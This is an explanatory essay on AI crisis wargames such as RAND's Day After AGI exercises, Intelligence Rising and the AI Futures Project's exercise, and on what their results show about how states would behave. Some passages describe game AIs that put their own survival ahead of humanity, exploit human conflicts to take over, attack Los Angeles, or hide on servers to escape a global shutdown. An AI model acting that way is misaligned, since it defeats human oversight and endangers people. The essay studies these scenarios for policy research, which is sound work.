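# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises as Evidence About How States Would Behave in AI Crises

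## What AI crisis games are and what they can be evidence of

AI crisis games are exercises in which people play governments and companies facing an emergency, a race or a negotiation over artificial intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. After they worked out advice for the President, the scenario jumped forward a week, and a briefer told them that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack.

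The Prussian army trained officers with wargames in the 19th century, and from the 1950s RAND ran "political-military" games about how a crisis might unfold between nuclear powers, as Bartels, Frank and colleagues (2022) recount in *Gaming Undergoverned Spaces*. Designers now use wargames to study AI, a technology with few crises on record, and people who did not attend the games have to judge how much, if anything, the players' choices reveal about real governments.

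### The terms, and one turn of play

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, and those decisions affect what happens next. It need not involve a battle. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, said on the podcast Risk Calculus that a game needs only people who want different things, such as residents, a city planner and property developers in a dispute. A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually lasting hours, in which players respond to a scenario in assigned roles. Role-play means deciding as a particular officeholder or country would. Practitioners use these terms loosely. Bartels, Frank and colleagues list "crisis game", "serious game", "tabletop simulation" and several other names for events that fit one broad definition.

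Because these terms are used loosely, readers may not be able to tell whether the players' decisions affected what happened next. In a scripted scenario, the designers fix the next stage in advance. RAND's players, for example, would have met the rogue AI agents in their second turn whatever they had advised in the first. In free play, participants may propose any action, and the story depends on what they do. Players who threaten a rival therefore have to deal with its response, which they would not in a scripted exercise. In both forms, a facilitator presents the scenario and leads the play. Free play also needs adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' actions by rules, dice, a model or the facilitator's judgement.

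In a made-up example of one turn, four teams play the United States, China and one AI company in each country. The facilitator tells everyone that the American company has a model that can do much of its researchers' work, and that Beijing knows. Each team then confers in private and hands in its choices without seeing anyone else's. The US team offers talks and orders its company to tighten security, the Chinese team tries to steal the model, and each company divides its computing power between faster research and safety work. The facilitator works out the results of all these choices together, perhaps rolling a die for the theft with odds that depend on each side's cyber strength, and announces that the thieves got part of the model and left traces. The next turn starts with that news, and the US team has to decide whether the talks go ahead.

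*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes this order of play, in which teams commit to actions in secret and the actions are then resolved together, in Intelligence Rising, a race game run by AI researchers. It also describes other ways to adjudicate. Some organisers appoint a "white cell", one or more people who only judge outcomes, so that players don't have to trust the facilitator to be impartial. In a matrix game, a grid helps the adjudicator weigh each action by the resources a team has put behind it.

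Adjudication is harder for an AI crisis than for a tank battle. A designer can use the ratio of forces and the terrain to estimate the chance that one armoured unit destroys another, but there is no comparable method for social and political effects. Bartels, Frank and colleagues give the example of casualties, which rally some populations behind a war and exhaust others. In the made-up turn, the US players decide how to respond to the theft, but the facilitator has already decided that the theft partly succeeded and that Washington found out. If the talks then collapse, the result depends on both the players' behaviour and the facilitator's opinion about cybersecurity, and anyone who cites it needs to know what each contributed.

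### Four types of policy game

Bartels starts with which way information is meant to flow, before any choice of rules. Designers of a teaching game want players to absorb the designers' view of a problem by playing, while designers of a research game want to draw something out of the players. She then divides research games by whether the designers are studying a problem or trying out solutions, and by whether the audience is the people involved in the game or outsiders whom the designers will have to persuade with the data. The table combines her account on Risk Calculus with Gruetzemacher and colleagues' summary of her typology.

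| Type | What the designers want to find out | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | How experts understand the parts of a problem and the links between them | People involved in the game |
| Innovation | Which new options exist beyond the usual ones | People involved in the game |
| Alternative conditions | How decisions change when the situation changes | Outsiders |
| Evaluation | How a proposed plan performs, and what goes wrong with it | Outsiders |

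The alternative-conditions game is the most useful of the four for supporting a claim about behaviour. Bartels compares it to A/B testing. Suppose 20 groups face the same crisis, and some, chosen by coin toss, have a working hotline to Beijing. If the groups with the hotline escalate less often, the hotline is a good candidate for the cause, because little else differs systematically between the groups. This evidence about how a condition changes players' decisions remains useful even if the players are all more cautious, or all more reckless, than real ministers.

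The other types of game provide less direct evidence about behaviour. A system-exploration game produces data about how experts understand the problem, though their understanding may be good. An innovation game can produce a move that nobody had considered, but it doesn't show how often a government would make that move. An evaluation game can show how opposing players respond to a plan, if they are free to respond as they like. Bartels calls this a way to find the ugly second-order consequences of an idea, but she declines to say that it validates the idea.

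Many AI exercises are for system exploration or teaching. They take these forms because AI crises are still poorly understood. Smith and colleagues present gaming as a way to find out how a poorly understood problem is structured, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a primarily pedagogical game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures. Bartels, Frank and colleagues use a scale from the wargaming scholar John Hanley that matches methods to how much analysts know about a problem. Statistics suit problems with known measures and many observations. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, suits problems in which analysts know the actors, their options and their payoffs. Games suit problems in which analysts do not yet know the main elements or how they connect. *Experimental wargames to address the complexity-scarcity GAP* similarly describes security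 scenarios that are too complex to model from first principles and have too few historical cases to generalise from.

Bartels's rule is to use real-world observations wherever good ones exist and games where they do not. AI crises call for games under this rule, since governments had handled hardly any such crises before 2026. The rule is sensible, but the shortage of cases that makes a game the best available tool also leaves analysts with little to check the game's results against.

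### Could happen, tends to happen, will probably happen

A report on a game may claim that something could happen, that players tend to do it under the game's rules, or that real states will probably do it. Suppose one group in the Los Angeles scenario decides in its first turn that China launched the attack and advises the President to send warships towards Taiwan.

That single run is fairly strong evidence that a US government could mistake runaway AI for a Chinese attack, because informed people took each step towards that mistake using the information they had, without being told to. The claim still depends on the scenario. If AI agents could not mount such an attack, or if investigators would trace it within an hour, the mistake is possible only in the game. But someone writing a contingency plan may need only a plausible path to disaster, which one good run can supply.

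To say that groups in this position *tend* to blame China, researchers need many runs with different people, a rule fixed beforehand for what counts as blaming China, and a scenario that leaves other answers open. A handful of runs is not enough, because even if the true rate were only 47%, four independent groups would all blame China about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Smith and colleagues leave the search for trends to later analysis, once they have enough runs of a single scenario.

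Even a consistent pattern across games depends on the rules that produced it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they observe that companies outpace governments in most games. The observation is accurate, and players could have prevented this outcome, but a reader who already knew the designers' assumption learns less from it than they might expect from the number of games. Bartels, Frank and colleagues warn more generally that rules based on theory can work well for teaching, but in research they risk building in the behaviour that the game was meant to reveal.

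Forecasting that the real US government would probably blame China requires all of this, plus an argument that the exercise resembles the White House in the respects that matter. Real officials have intelligence agencies that can investigate, allies to consult, a Congress, and more than two hours to decide. They could also lose their careers if they started a war by mistake. Some of these differences would make a real government slower to accuse China, and some might make it quicker. Researchers can't learn which effect is stronger by repeating the same exercise. They need evidence from outside the game, such as a comparison between role-play and decisions that governments later took.

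The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that studies wargames, holds that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain why and how an outcome came about. The first part may be too strong, because a result that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false is some evidence for the claim, however weak. The second part suggests the best use of a transcript, which is to work out why the players acted as they did. For example, players might blame China because the briefing held no technical evidence and a rival state was the most familiar suspect, in which case an analyst can ask whether real officials would lack the same evidence in the first days of a crisis. But if they blamed China because the facilitator was hurrying them towards a decision, the result probably doesn't apply outside the game.

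Wargame designers often do not promise forecasts. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks guide for officials who commission games, says that broad questions are likely to generate areas for further analysis and that focused questions will often generate more specific hypotheses. By this account, even a focused game usually produces hypotheses that still need to be tested.

### Recommending, predicting and acting in role

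What players say can also be evidence of different things. Suppose a former defence official plays the Secretary of Defense. Asked what the United States should do, she recommends waiting until investigators have identified the attacker. Asked what the present administration would do, she predicts a strike within days. Then the Chinese team moves its ships, and in role she orders the fleet to sea. Her recommendation is evidence of what an experienced person thinks wise, and her prediction is evidence of what she believes about other people. Only the order is a decision made under the pressure of the game, and even she may not have expected it.

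Reports often group these under phrases such as "participants favoured" or "participants felt". The design of the exercise can help to tell them apart. RAND's players mostly make recommendations to a President who is not in the room. They do so in what Smith and colleagues call light role-play, representing the interests of an office without having to imitate anyone who has held it. At the end they judge their earlier advice, and in some runs they also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it. By then they are no longer in role. A finding that the country needs a better shutdown plan is advice from well-placed people, and it does not show what they or their successors would do without one.

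Bartels similarly distinguishes a game from a workshop, where experts offer opinions about what might happen and nobody takes a role. Whether players' actions or experts' predictions come closer to real decisions is an empirical question. Acting in role looks more like real decision-making, but a player may respond mainly to the people across the table, while an expert can draw on everything she knows about a particular president or ministry, including facts that the game leaves out.

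Bartels told Risk Calculus that in games about escalation, a group's decision often differs from the average of what its members would have chosen alone. Researchers call this shift process loss. Real cabinets are groups too, so the shift may reflect how governments decide, or it may be an artefact of strangers spending an afternoon together. Bartels says that the field is only beginning to find out. Until it does, readers would want a report to include both the group's decision and what each member would have chosen alone, which a short private questionnaire before the discussion would record.

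### Who runs AI exercises, and why

Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, divides the uses of wargaming into teaching, exploration and analysis. Organisers of AI exercises usually have more than one of these purposes, and often want to persuade as well. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, one of RAND's centres has produced hundreds of simulations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, to help policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners prepare. Intelligence Rising has been run for AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, sometimes for a fee, both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A game meant to raise awareness of a danger has to expose players to it, so how often the danger arises in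 play is weak evidence of how likely it is in reality. University groups and the Hoover Institution are more interested in the method itself, and Hoover is building an open archive of wargames and their data so that researchers can look for patterns across many games.

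## Race games run by AI researchers

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". He and colleagues in Britain and the United States developed the idea into Intelligence Rising, a game in which governments and technology companies compete to build very advanced AI. Members of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, built their own exercise and drew on it for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems that help build their successors become superhuman by the end of 2027.

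Players in both games may propose any action, but the designers decided some important facts about AI in advance, including roughly how fast it improves. Readers can more easily distinguish these facts from the players' choices in Intelligence Rising, because its designers have published most of the rules.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The first of these games had few rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants, who played many kinds of roles and could try any action they liked. In one run, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment stood at 17.1%, several sources had told the New York Times that somebody had built AGI, and China was about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. The facilitator decided how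 technology progressed and what the players' actions led to, so this scenario reflects the facilitator's judgment at least as much as the players' choices.

Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This is a good way to find futures nobody had considered, but it means players made some of the strange moves in those runs because they had been asked to include unlikely actions.

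The later version has four teams: the United States, China, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese company such as Tencent or Baidu. The designers had experimented with other roles and found that actors who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. A game has four to six rounds. Each round takes about half an hour and represents two years, in the following order:

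1. The teams plan in private and negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public. It might pass a law, recruit researchers, move troops or hack a rival.
3. Each team assigns its "AI talent" to basic research or to products, openly or in secret.
4. The facilitator resolves all these choices together, reports secret results only to the teams concerned, and narrates the new state of the world.

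Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, which affect its chances when it acts. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and counts each 5 or 6 as a success. Each die succeeds a third of the time. If one success is enough, a roll of three dice succeeds about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), and a roll of six about 91%. In the 2020 version, teams rolled one die for each unit of talent they put into a project.

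Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries are needed for others. It has two branches, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an AI that pursues goals as an agent, or "comprehensive AI services", many separate systems that can do a similar range of work. The designers call both "radically transformative AI". Earlier discoveries also bring rewards that speed up research. On one card, for example, a general language model gives its developer an extra unit of talent, which helps with the next discovery. A team that gets ahead therefore tends to stay ahead, so the rules give everyone a reason to race even without geopolitics.

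New products also create "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, which players can spend actions on reducing. If they don't, the global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls.

A team wins if one of its powers stays at least three points above the next highest for a full round, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures. Teams can research safety technologies in advance, but a dice roll usually determines whether the final system is safe.

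The facilitator still makes many rulings, and facilitators sometimes ruled differently from one another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the examples of resolving the nationalisation of a company and deciding how safe an advanced system is. The safety ruling can determine whether humanity survives the game.

### The players and the evidence from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Three of the four researchers had helped design the game, and one or two of those three facilitated each game. The study's evidence is mainly what these three remembered and thought important.

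After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form with the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as agreements, military threats and espionage. They had forms for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, the one researcher who had not facilitated, reminded each facilitator of their own documented games. Each facilitator then worked alone to list what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviours recur, and how running the game had changed their views. Saeri then led a session in which the three facilitators grouped their answers into clusters.

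Writing the lists separately reduces the chance that one person's memory dominates. The three accounts still aren't independent, because the facilitators, as they acknowledge, had been comparing notes and adjusting the game together for years. The forms could have supported a rough count for 17 games, but the findings mostly describe frequency with phrases such as "most games", "quite a few" and "a large minority". There appears to be no published tally of how the 43 games ended.

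The players usually knew a good deal about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on catastrophic risks. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. The organisers ran 21 games in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight online.

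None of the categories is a government department. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, that he would like to run the game in Washington, especially for members of the Trump administration. Until then, the players representing the American and Chinese governments had mostly been young, well-educated Europeans and Americans interested in AI risk. Their expertise helps much more with questions such as what a company might do with a stolen model than with how the Chinese leadership would respond to a proposed treaty.

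### Racing to deploy

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted their observations into twelve recurring patterns, several of which concern races. When all research was public, companies almost always raced one another for new capabilities. In most games, the American and Chinese governments also competed through their companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships. In a large minority of games, they competed directly, which often required nationalising a company first.

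Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important AI safety was, then put most of their own researchers on making AI more capable. As they neared transformative AI, they hurried to fill the gaps in safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all games, when a team was about to deploy such a system, the facilitator explicitly offered it the choice to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players were already worried about AI safety before the game.

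The scoring may explain much of this result, the most striking in the study. Suppose two teams can deploy in the last round. Our team's system is safe with probability *p* and the rival's with probability *q*, and if either deployed system is unsafe, everyone loses. If both teams deploy, our team wins with probability *p* × *q*. If our team waits while the rival deploys, the rival wins with probability *q*. Let *v* be the value our team places on a rival victory, on a scale where its own victory counts as 1 and disaster as 0. Deploying is better than waiting when *pq* > *vq*, or *p* > *v*.

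The briefing's victory conditions give a team nothing for surviving a rival's success, so for someone playing strictly to win, *v* is zero. It then makes sense to deploy a system with a one-in-ten chance of being safe. A real president might think a world led by the rival was bad and still prefer it to a 90% chance of catastrophe. In that case, *v* is well above 0.1 and waiting is better.

Waiting can be the better choice if each team expects the other to wait, because both could then do more safety research and deploy later with better odds of a safe outcome. But a game with a known end removes this main reward for waiting in the last round, when players have to decide and can no longer deploy later.

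Players may have ignored the scoring and done what they thought a chief executive would do. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking players, in a short interview after the game, why they had deployed and whether they would have done so with three more rounds to play.

In another common ending, several teams reach transformative AI in the final round, often after someone publishes a breakthrough or steals one. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to produce a bad ending. If three teams deploy and each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8³, or about 51%. Each additional system would also add risk outside the game, as long as a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe and the systems don't all succeed or fail for the same reason.

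Companies also outpaced governments in most games, partly because the designers built in that tendency. Much of the effect comes from the limit of two actions per round. In a five-round game, the US government has ten policy actions over ten years to deal with China, its own companies and every new concern, whereas real governments, though slow, can take more than one action a year.

The players still chose how to use those ten actions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the choices reactive and rarely inventive. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate large numbers of jobs or build transformative AI. Governments that acted firmly on safety at the start sometimes turned to other goals in later rounds. Global stability commonly fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round, mainly because nobody had dealt with the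 concerns or because the United States and China were attacking each other. The players' choices are weak evidence that informed people find it hard to regulate ahead of a technology, though not evidence about how quickly the technology will arrive.

The designers also chose that speed. In 2019 they made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would consider that it might come sooner than they expected. They later judged the faster pace surprisingly accurate. That accuracy was due to the designers or to luck, and playing the game 43 times did not test it.

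### Theft and attacks

Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Early on, governments and companies used cyber power to copy or sabotage each other's research. Later, cyber power was often decisive, because one side commonly led in AI research while the other led in hacking. A successful theft in the final round could give both sides transformative AI. Players who had spent hours building a lead were often caught unprepared because they had not secured it. Even when companies and governments pooled their cyber power in defence, the attacker could still win the dice roll.

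These results are plausible, since a model is a file that can be copied, but they could also reflect the game's rules. Cyber power is one of the ways to win outright, teams can use it secretly, and the facilitator decides on the spot what a successful hack obtains. The number of thefts is therefore not evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. Players' readiness to try is more informative. In the facilitators' experience, players seemed to think that hacking broke fewer norms than using military force. The facilitators also found that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because everyone can see hard power.

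In quite a few games, the side that was behind, usually a government and its national company, attacked to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Most attacks were cyber operations or conventional force, but players used nuclear weapons in a few games. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. Military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the surviving teams a reason to deploy quickly.

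The players' reasoning makes sense. If the first state to get transformative AI can dominate the others permanently, a state that is about to lose the race may see war as the smaller risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the game greatly increased their concern about such a conflict. These runs are reasonable evidence that a state might attack for this reason, but not of how often one would. A player who is losing with half an hour left can start a war without suffering its consequences. The players also knew that transformative AI was coming, while a real government would have to judge uncertain intelligence about a rival's secret project.

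Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often. In around a third of the most recent games, the competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, and Chinese forces seized the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. This set American companies back but did not stop AI progress, and the facilitators concluded that Taiwan was important but not decisive. Their conclusion depends partly on their assumption that TSMC's new plant in Arizona would be producing by 2026 or 2027. They note that a delay to 2028 could make the loss of Taiwan worse than their games had shown.

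### Agreements that players reached and broke

Companies and governments in the same country cooperated fairly easily. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their turns jointly without being told to. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they wanted something in return, such as light regulation. In some games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did.

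The facilitators' rulings reinforced this difference. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator might require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. China's team could nationalise more freely, and the facilitators then observed that China coordinated its AI development better. The extra obstacles are realistic enough, but the observation largely reflects what the facilitators believed about the two political systems.

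Only a few games produced a deal between the countries to slow down or to develop transformative AI together. The two sides often tried to negotiate as transformative AI approached, but they usually ran out of time before finding terms both could accept. When they did reach a deal, the facilitator could run a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into ways to verify compliance. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources chose to cheat.

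Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that defections are common. Agreements often broke, but individual parties may still have complied most of the time. If each of four teams independently complies 80% of the time, at least one will cheat in about 59% of cases (1 − 0.8⁴). It therefore matters for policy what happens after the first violation. A treaty that can survive one violation, because the other members detect it early and respond in a limited way, can work with much less compliance than one that fails unless every member complies.

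The check may also encourage the cheating it measures. A facilitator who takes each team aside and asks whether it wants to defect is suggesting the idea and promising secrecy. A government that broke a real agreement would instead need many people to cooperate and keep quiet, possibly for years.

A dice roll, influenced by events in the game, decided the American presidency every second round, which added another difficulty. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the United States often broke with its earlier policy in the next round, and other states could no longer rely on existing agreements. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But this finding mainly reflects what the players expected Republicans to do, since he and his colleagues report that the effect depended on how players portrayed the new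 president. They also report that even American players were poor at switching quickly from one party's president to the other's.

Their portrayal of China needs the same caution. Players usually made China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more predictable. When China won, someone had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Over the years, the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. Since most players came from Europe and the United States, the games show how such players imagine China. The facilitators note that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and they doubt that playing a role confidently meant playing it accurately.

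Their argument about autonomy does not depend on these portrayals. If states believe that a rival's victory means permanent subjection, they have a reason to attack or to deploy an unsafe system. A credible promise that the loser will keep its government and values reduces that reason. In the earlier calculation, the promise raises *v*, so a team needs to be more confident in its own system before deploying makes sense. Such a promise is hard to make credible because the winner might be strong enough to ignore it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see a need for technical measures built into the AI systems, and for inspections to verify them. Rivals would have to cooperate on some of their most sensitive technology to arrange this.

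The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several rounds and agreed on thorough verification. Pausing before AGI to allow time for safety checks also often prevented disaster, though the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Even when players were cautious, a dice roll usually decided the ending, because the designers do not assume that good governance solves the technical problem.

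### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a much shorter period in more detail, and one person plays the AI. The project's members used such exercises, along with research and their own forecasts, to prepare AI 2027, according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with two of the scenario's writers. *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, a reader's guide to the scenario, puts the number of exercises at roughly 25, by the writers' own count. The project's *About Us* page invites other organisations to run the exercise or have the project run it for them.

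In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the US President, another the President's chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the play. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in AI 2027. The players chose how to respond, but most of the technological timetable was set in advance.

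Adler played the AI. At the start he rolled dice to decide what it valued, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. He rolled an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He had to pursue that goal as the AI became steadily more capable.

This method gives the other players an opponent that reacts to them, unlike the safety roll in Intelligence Rising. As Adler points out, he isn't a superintelligence, and a real one could presumably make better plans, so the exercise may be too easy for the humans. A facilitator who is generous to the AI can also make it too hard, for example by ruling that the AI has persuaded somebody whom no real system could persuade. The players can't correct either error, because nobody knows what such an AI could do.

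One participant has described two further variants. In the first, the American leadership was much more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders were the worried and competent ones, and they found both AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the other players behaved roughly as participants expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

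In the second run, China could put its resources into safety but had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and not very concerned. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. The run began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Missile strikes destroyed data centres, and the AIs used conflicts between the human players to advance their own goals. An organiser thought the Chinese team could have pushed for a deal sooner and more aggressively.

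The first variant resembles a proposal that the AI Futures Project later published as AI 2040: Plan A. Lawfare summarises it as a scenario in which the United States and China become highly transparent about AI research to avoid a race. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote both scenarios, argues that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. The same applies to the run, which took a willing American government as a starting condition, so the players' success is not evidence of how likely such a government is. Their success does suggest that informed players could find a way to make a pause work if Washington wanted one, at least under this facilitator's rulings.

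A pause did not always save the players. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another AI wargame, played by well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. An AI openly went rogue, and the players agreed internationally to unplug every server. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. The joint decision to shut AI down happened in play, but the defeat did not, so it rests on the players' shared opinion about what such an AI could do.

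Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged and then adapted it. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played the adapted version in Warsaw for three hours. The scenario began in 2029, and after the second of four rounds the organisers announced that American companies had built AGI. The United States and China agreed to pause AI, but the agreement soon collapsed. The United States tightened controls on chip exports, and China stockpiled food to prepare for war. All of the organisation's runs ended with escalation between the two countries.

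The organisers warned that the game was not a prediction and was only as good as the players' ability to see the world as their characters did. Most of the Warsaw players knew far more about animal advocacy than about arms control, so the collapse of the pause in their game does little more than raise the question of what would hold a real one together. As with Intelligence Rising, there appears to be no public tally of how the AI Futures Project's own runs ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the published accounts are typical.

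### When players cooperate

The two games differ in ways that could affect how willing players are to cooperate:

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a round | Two years | A few months |
| Human roles | Two governments and two companies | Governments, companies, the AI safety community and others |
| The AI | A technology that players develop | A role that a person plays |
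| Whether the AI is safe | Safety research and a dice roll, usually at the end | Goals drawn by chance, then the AI player's choices |
| Pauses | Players have to negotiate them | Part of the starting situation in at least one variant |

Despite these differences, players in both games had trouble cooperating late in the game. In Intelligence Rising, hurried negotiations near the end usually failed, and the best results followed several rounds of building trust. The worried Chinese government in the AI Futures Project's variant had less than a year to build it. Short rounds exaggerate the problem, because players get minutes for talks that would take governments months. But if AI improved as fast as it does in AI 2027, governments would also be short of time.

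Whether the state seeking a deal is ahead or behind also seems to matter. A leader can offer to give up part of its lead, which the states behind it would value highly. The American team with a plan for a pause could make this offer, but the Chinese team couldn't. A state that is behind can threaten to attack, and in Intelligence Rising such states often did. However, the comparison is between single runs of the two variants, with different players and a different balance of power, so it can suggest this explanation but can't establish it.

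Players can unite against a visible danger, as they did when they unplugged the world's servers in response to the rogue AI. Intelligence Rising's facilitators similarly thought that complacent governments might return to the issue only after a "warning shot", an accident that alarms people but doesn't destroy them. Governments that wait for such an accident may reach agreement too late.

The hardest difference to interpret is whether a person plays the AI. A hostile AI player gives the other players a common opponent whose actions they can watch, which might make them cooperate more than they would against a risk represented only by a dice roll. It might also make them cooperate less, since an AI player can encourage their quarrels. Organisers could test this with an alternative-conditions game in which a person plays the AI for a randomly chosen half of the groups. Neither team appears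 to have published such a comparison.

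## Crisis meetings played by officials

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, such as the one about the attack on Los Angeles, every participant plays an American official. Nobody plays the AI, and there is no Chinese team, whereas in the race games a Chinese team can answer an American threat within minutes. Some participants have held the jobs they play, so they resemble the people who would decide in a real crisis more closely than the race games' players do.

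Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, which makes it easier to get busy people to attend. Around October 2025, when RAND published its first report on the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 exercises on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 or 14 players per exercise.

### How a Day After exercise works

Ten to 16 players form the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level part of the National Security Council that meets in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information and takes their questions. The players discuss what the United States should try to achieve, review courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend a response. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat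 the process.

The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless told otherwise, players assume that politics, foreign relations and technical vulnerabilities are the same as today, so they can use what they know about the real government. The results therefore depend on when the game was played. A group that met in spring 2025 assumed the US-China relations of that time and knew nothing of the AI incidents of 2026.

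A notetaker records the discussion under three headings. "Issues" are the judgements that the players' advice depended on, such as who was responsible for an attack. "Capabilities" are things they wished the government had, and "playbooks" are plans they wished already existed. The notetaker also records needs that players only implied. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all runs of a scenario.

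The resulting reports consist mostly of questions and wishes. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the wishes suit that goal well. They are weaker evidence about how a government would act, because players can ask for shutdown switches, backup power and better intelligence without giving up anything in return. The questions are more useful evidence. If a judgement on one of them changes the advice of one experienced group after another, it could well change the advice of a real cabinet.

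RAND adapted the format from its older "Day After" method. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* had already used exercises to explore how attacks on the systems behind electricity, payments and air traffic could affect American security.

### Who attacked Los Angeles

In Robot Insurgency, the scenario with the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, the attackers use self-driving cars, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks. By the time the players learn that rogue AI agents were responsible, the agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so the players have to guess the agents' goals.

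In all four runs, as Smith and colleagues report, players discussed who was most likely to have done it, and their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Part they saw for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
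| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Necessary partner |

Unsurprisingly, people would confront an attacker and cooperate with a fellow victim. The more useful finding is that the players thought they could not do both. A government that is rushing forces towards the Taiwan Strait can't easily ask Beijing to help it shut down networks in the same week. The players would have to choose before they knew who was responsible, and a wrong choice would make it harder to switch to the right one later.

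The players have to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that China carried out the attack, *A* the harm from cooperating with a guilty China, and *B* the harm from confronting an innocent one. Confronting China is better than cooperating when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the players should confront China once they think it is more likely than not to be guilty. If wrongly starting a war is four times as bad as wrongly trusting China, they should be at least 80% sure of its guilt before confronting it.

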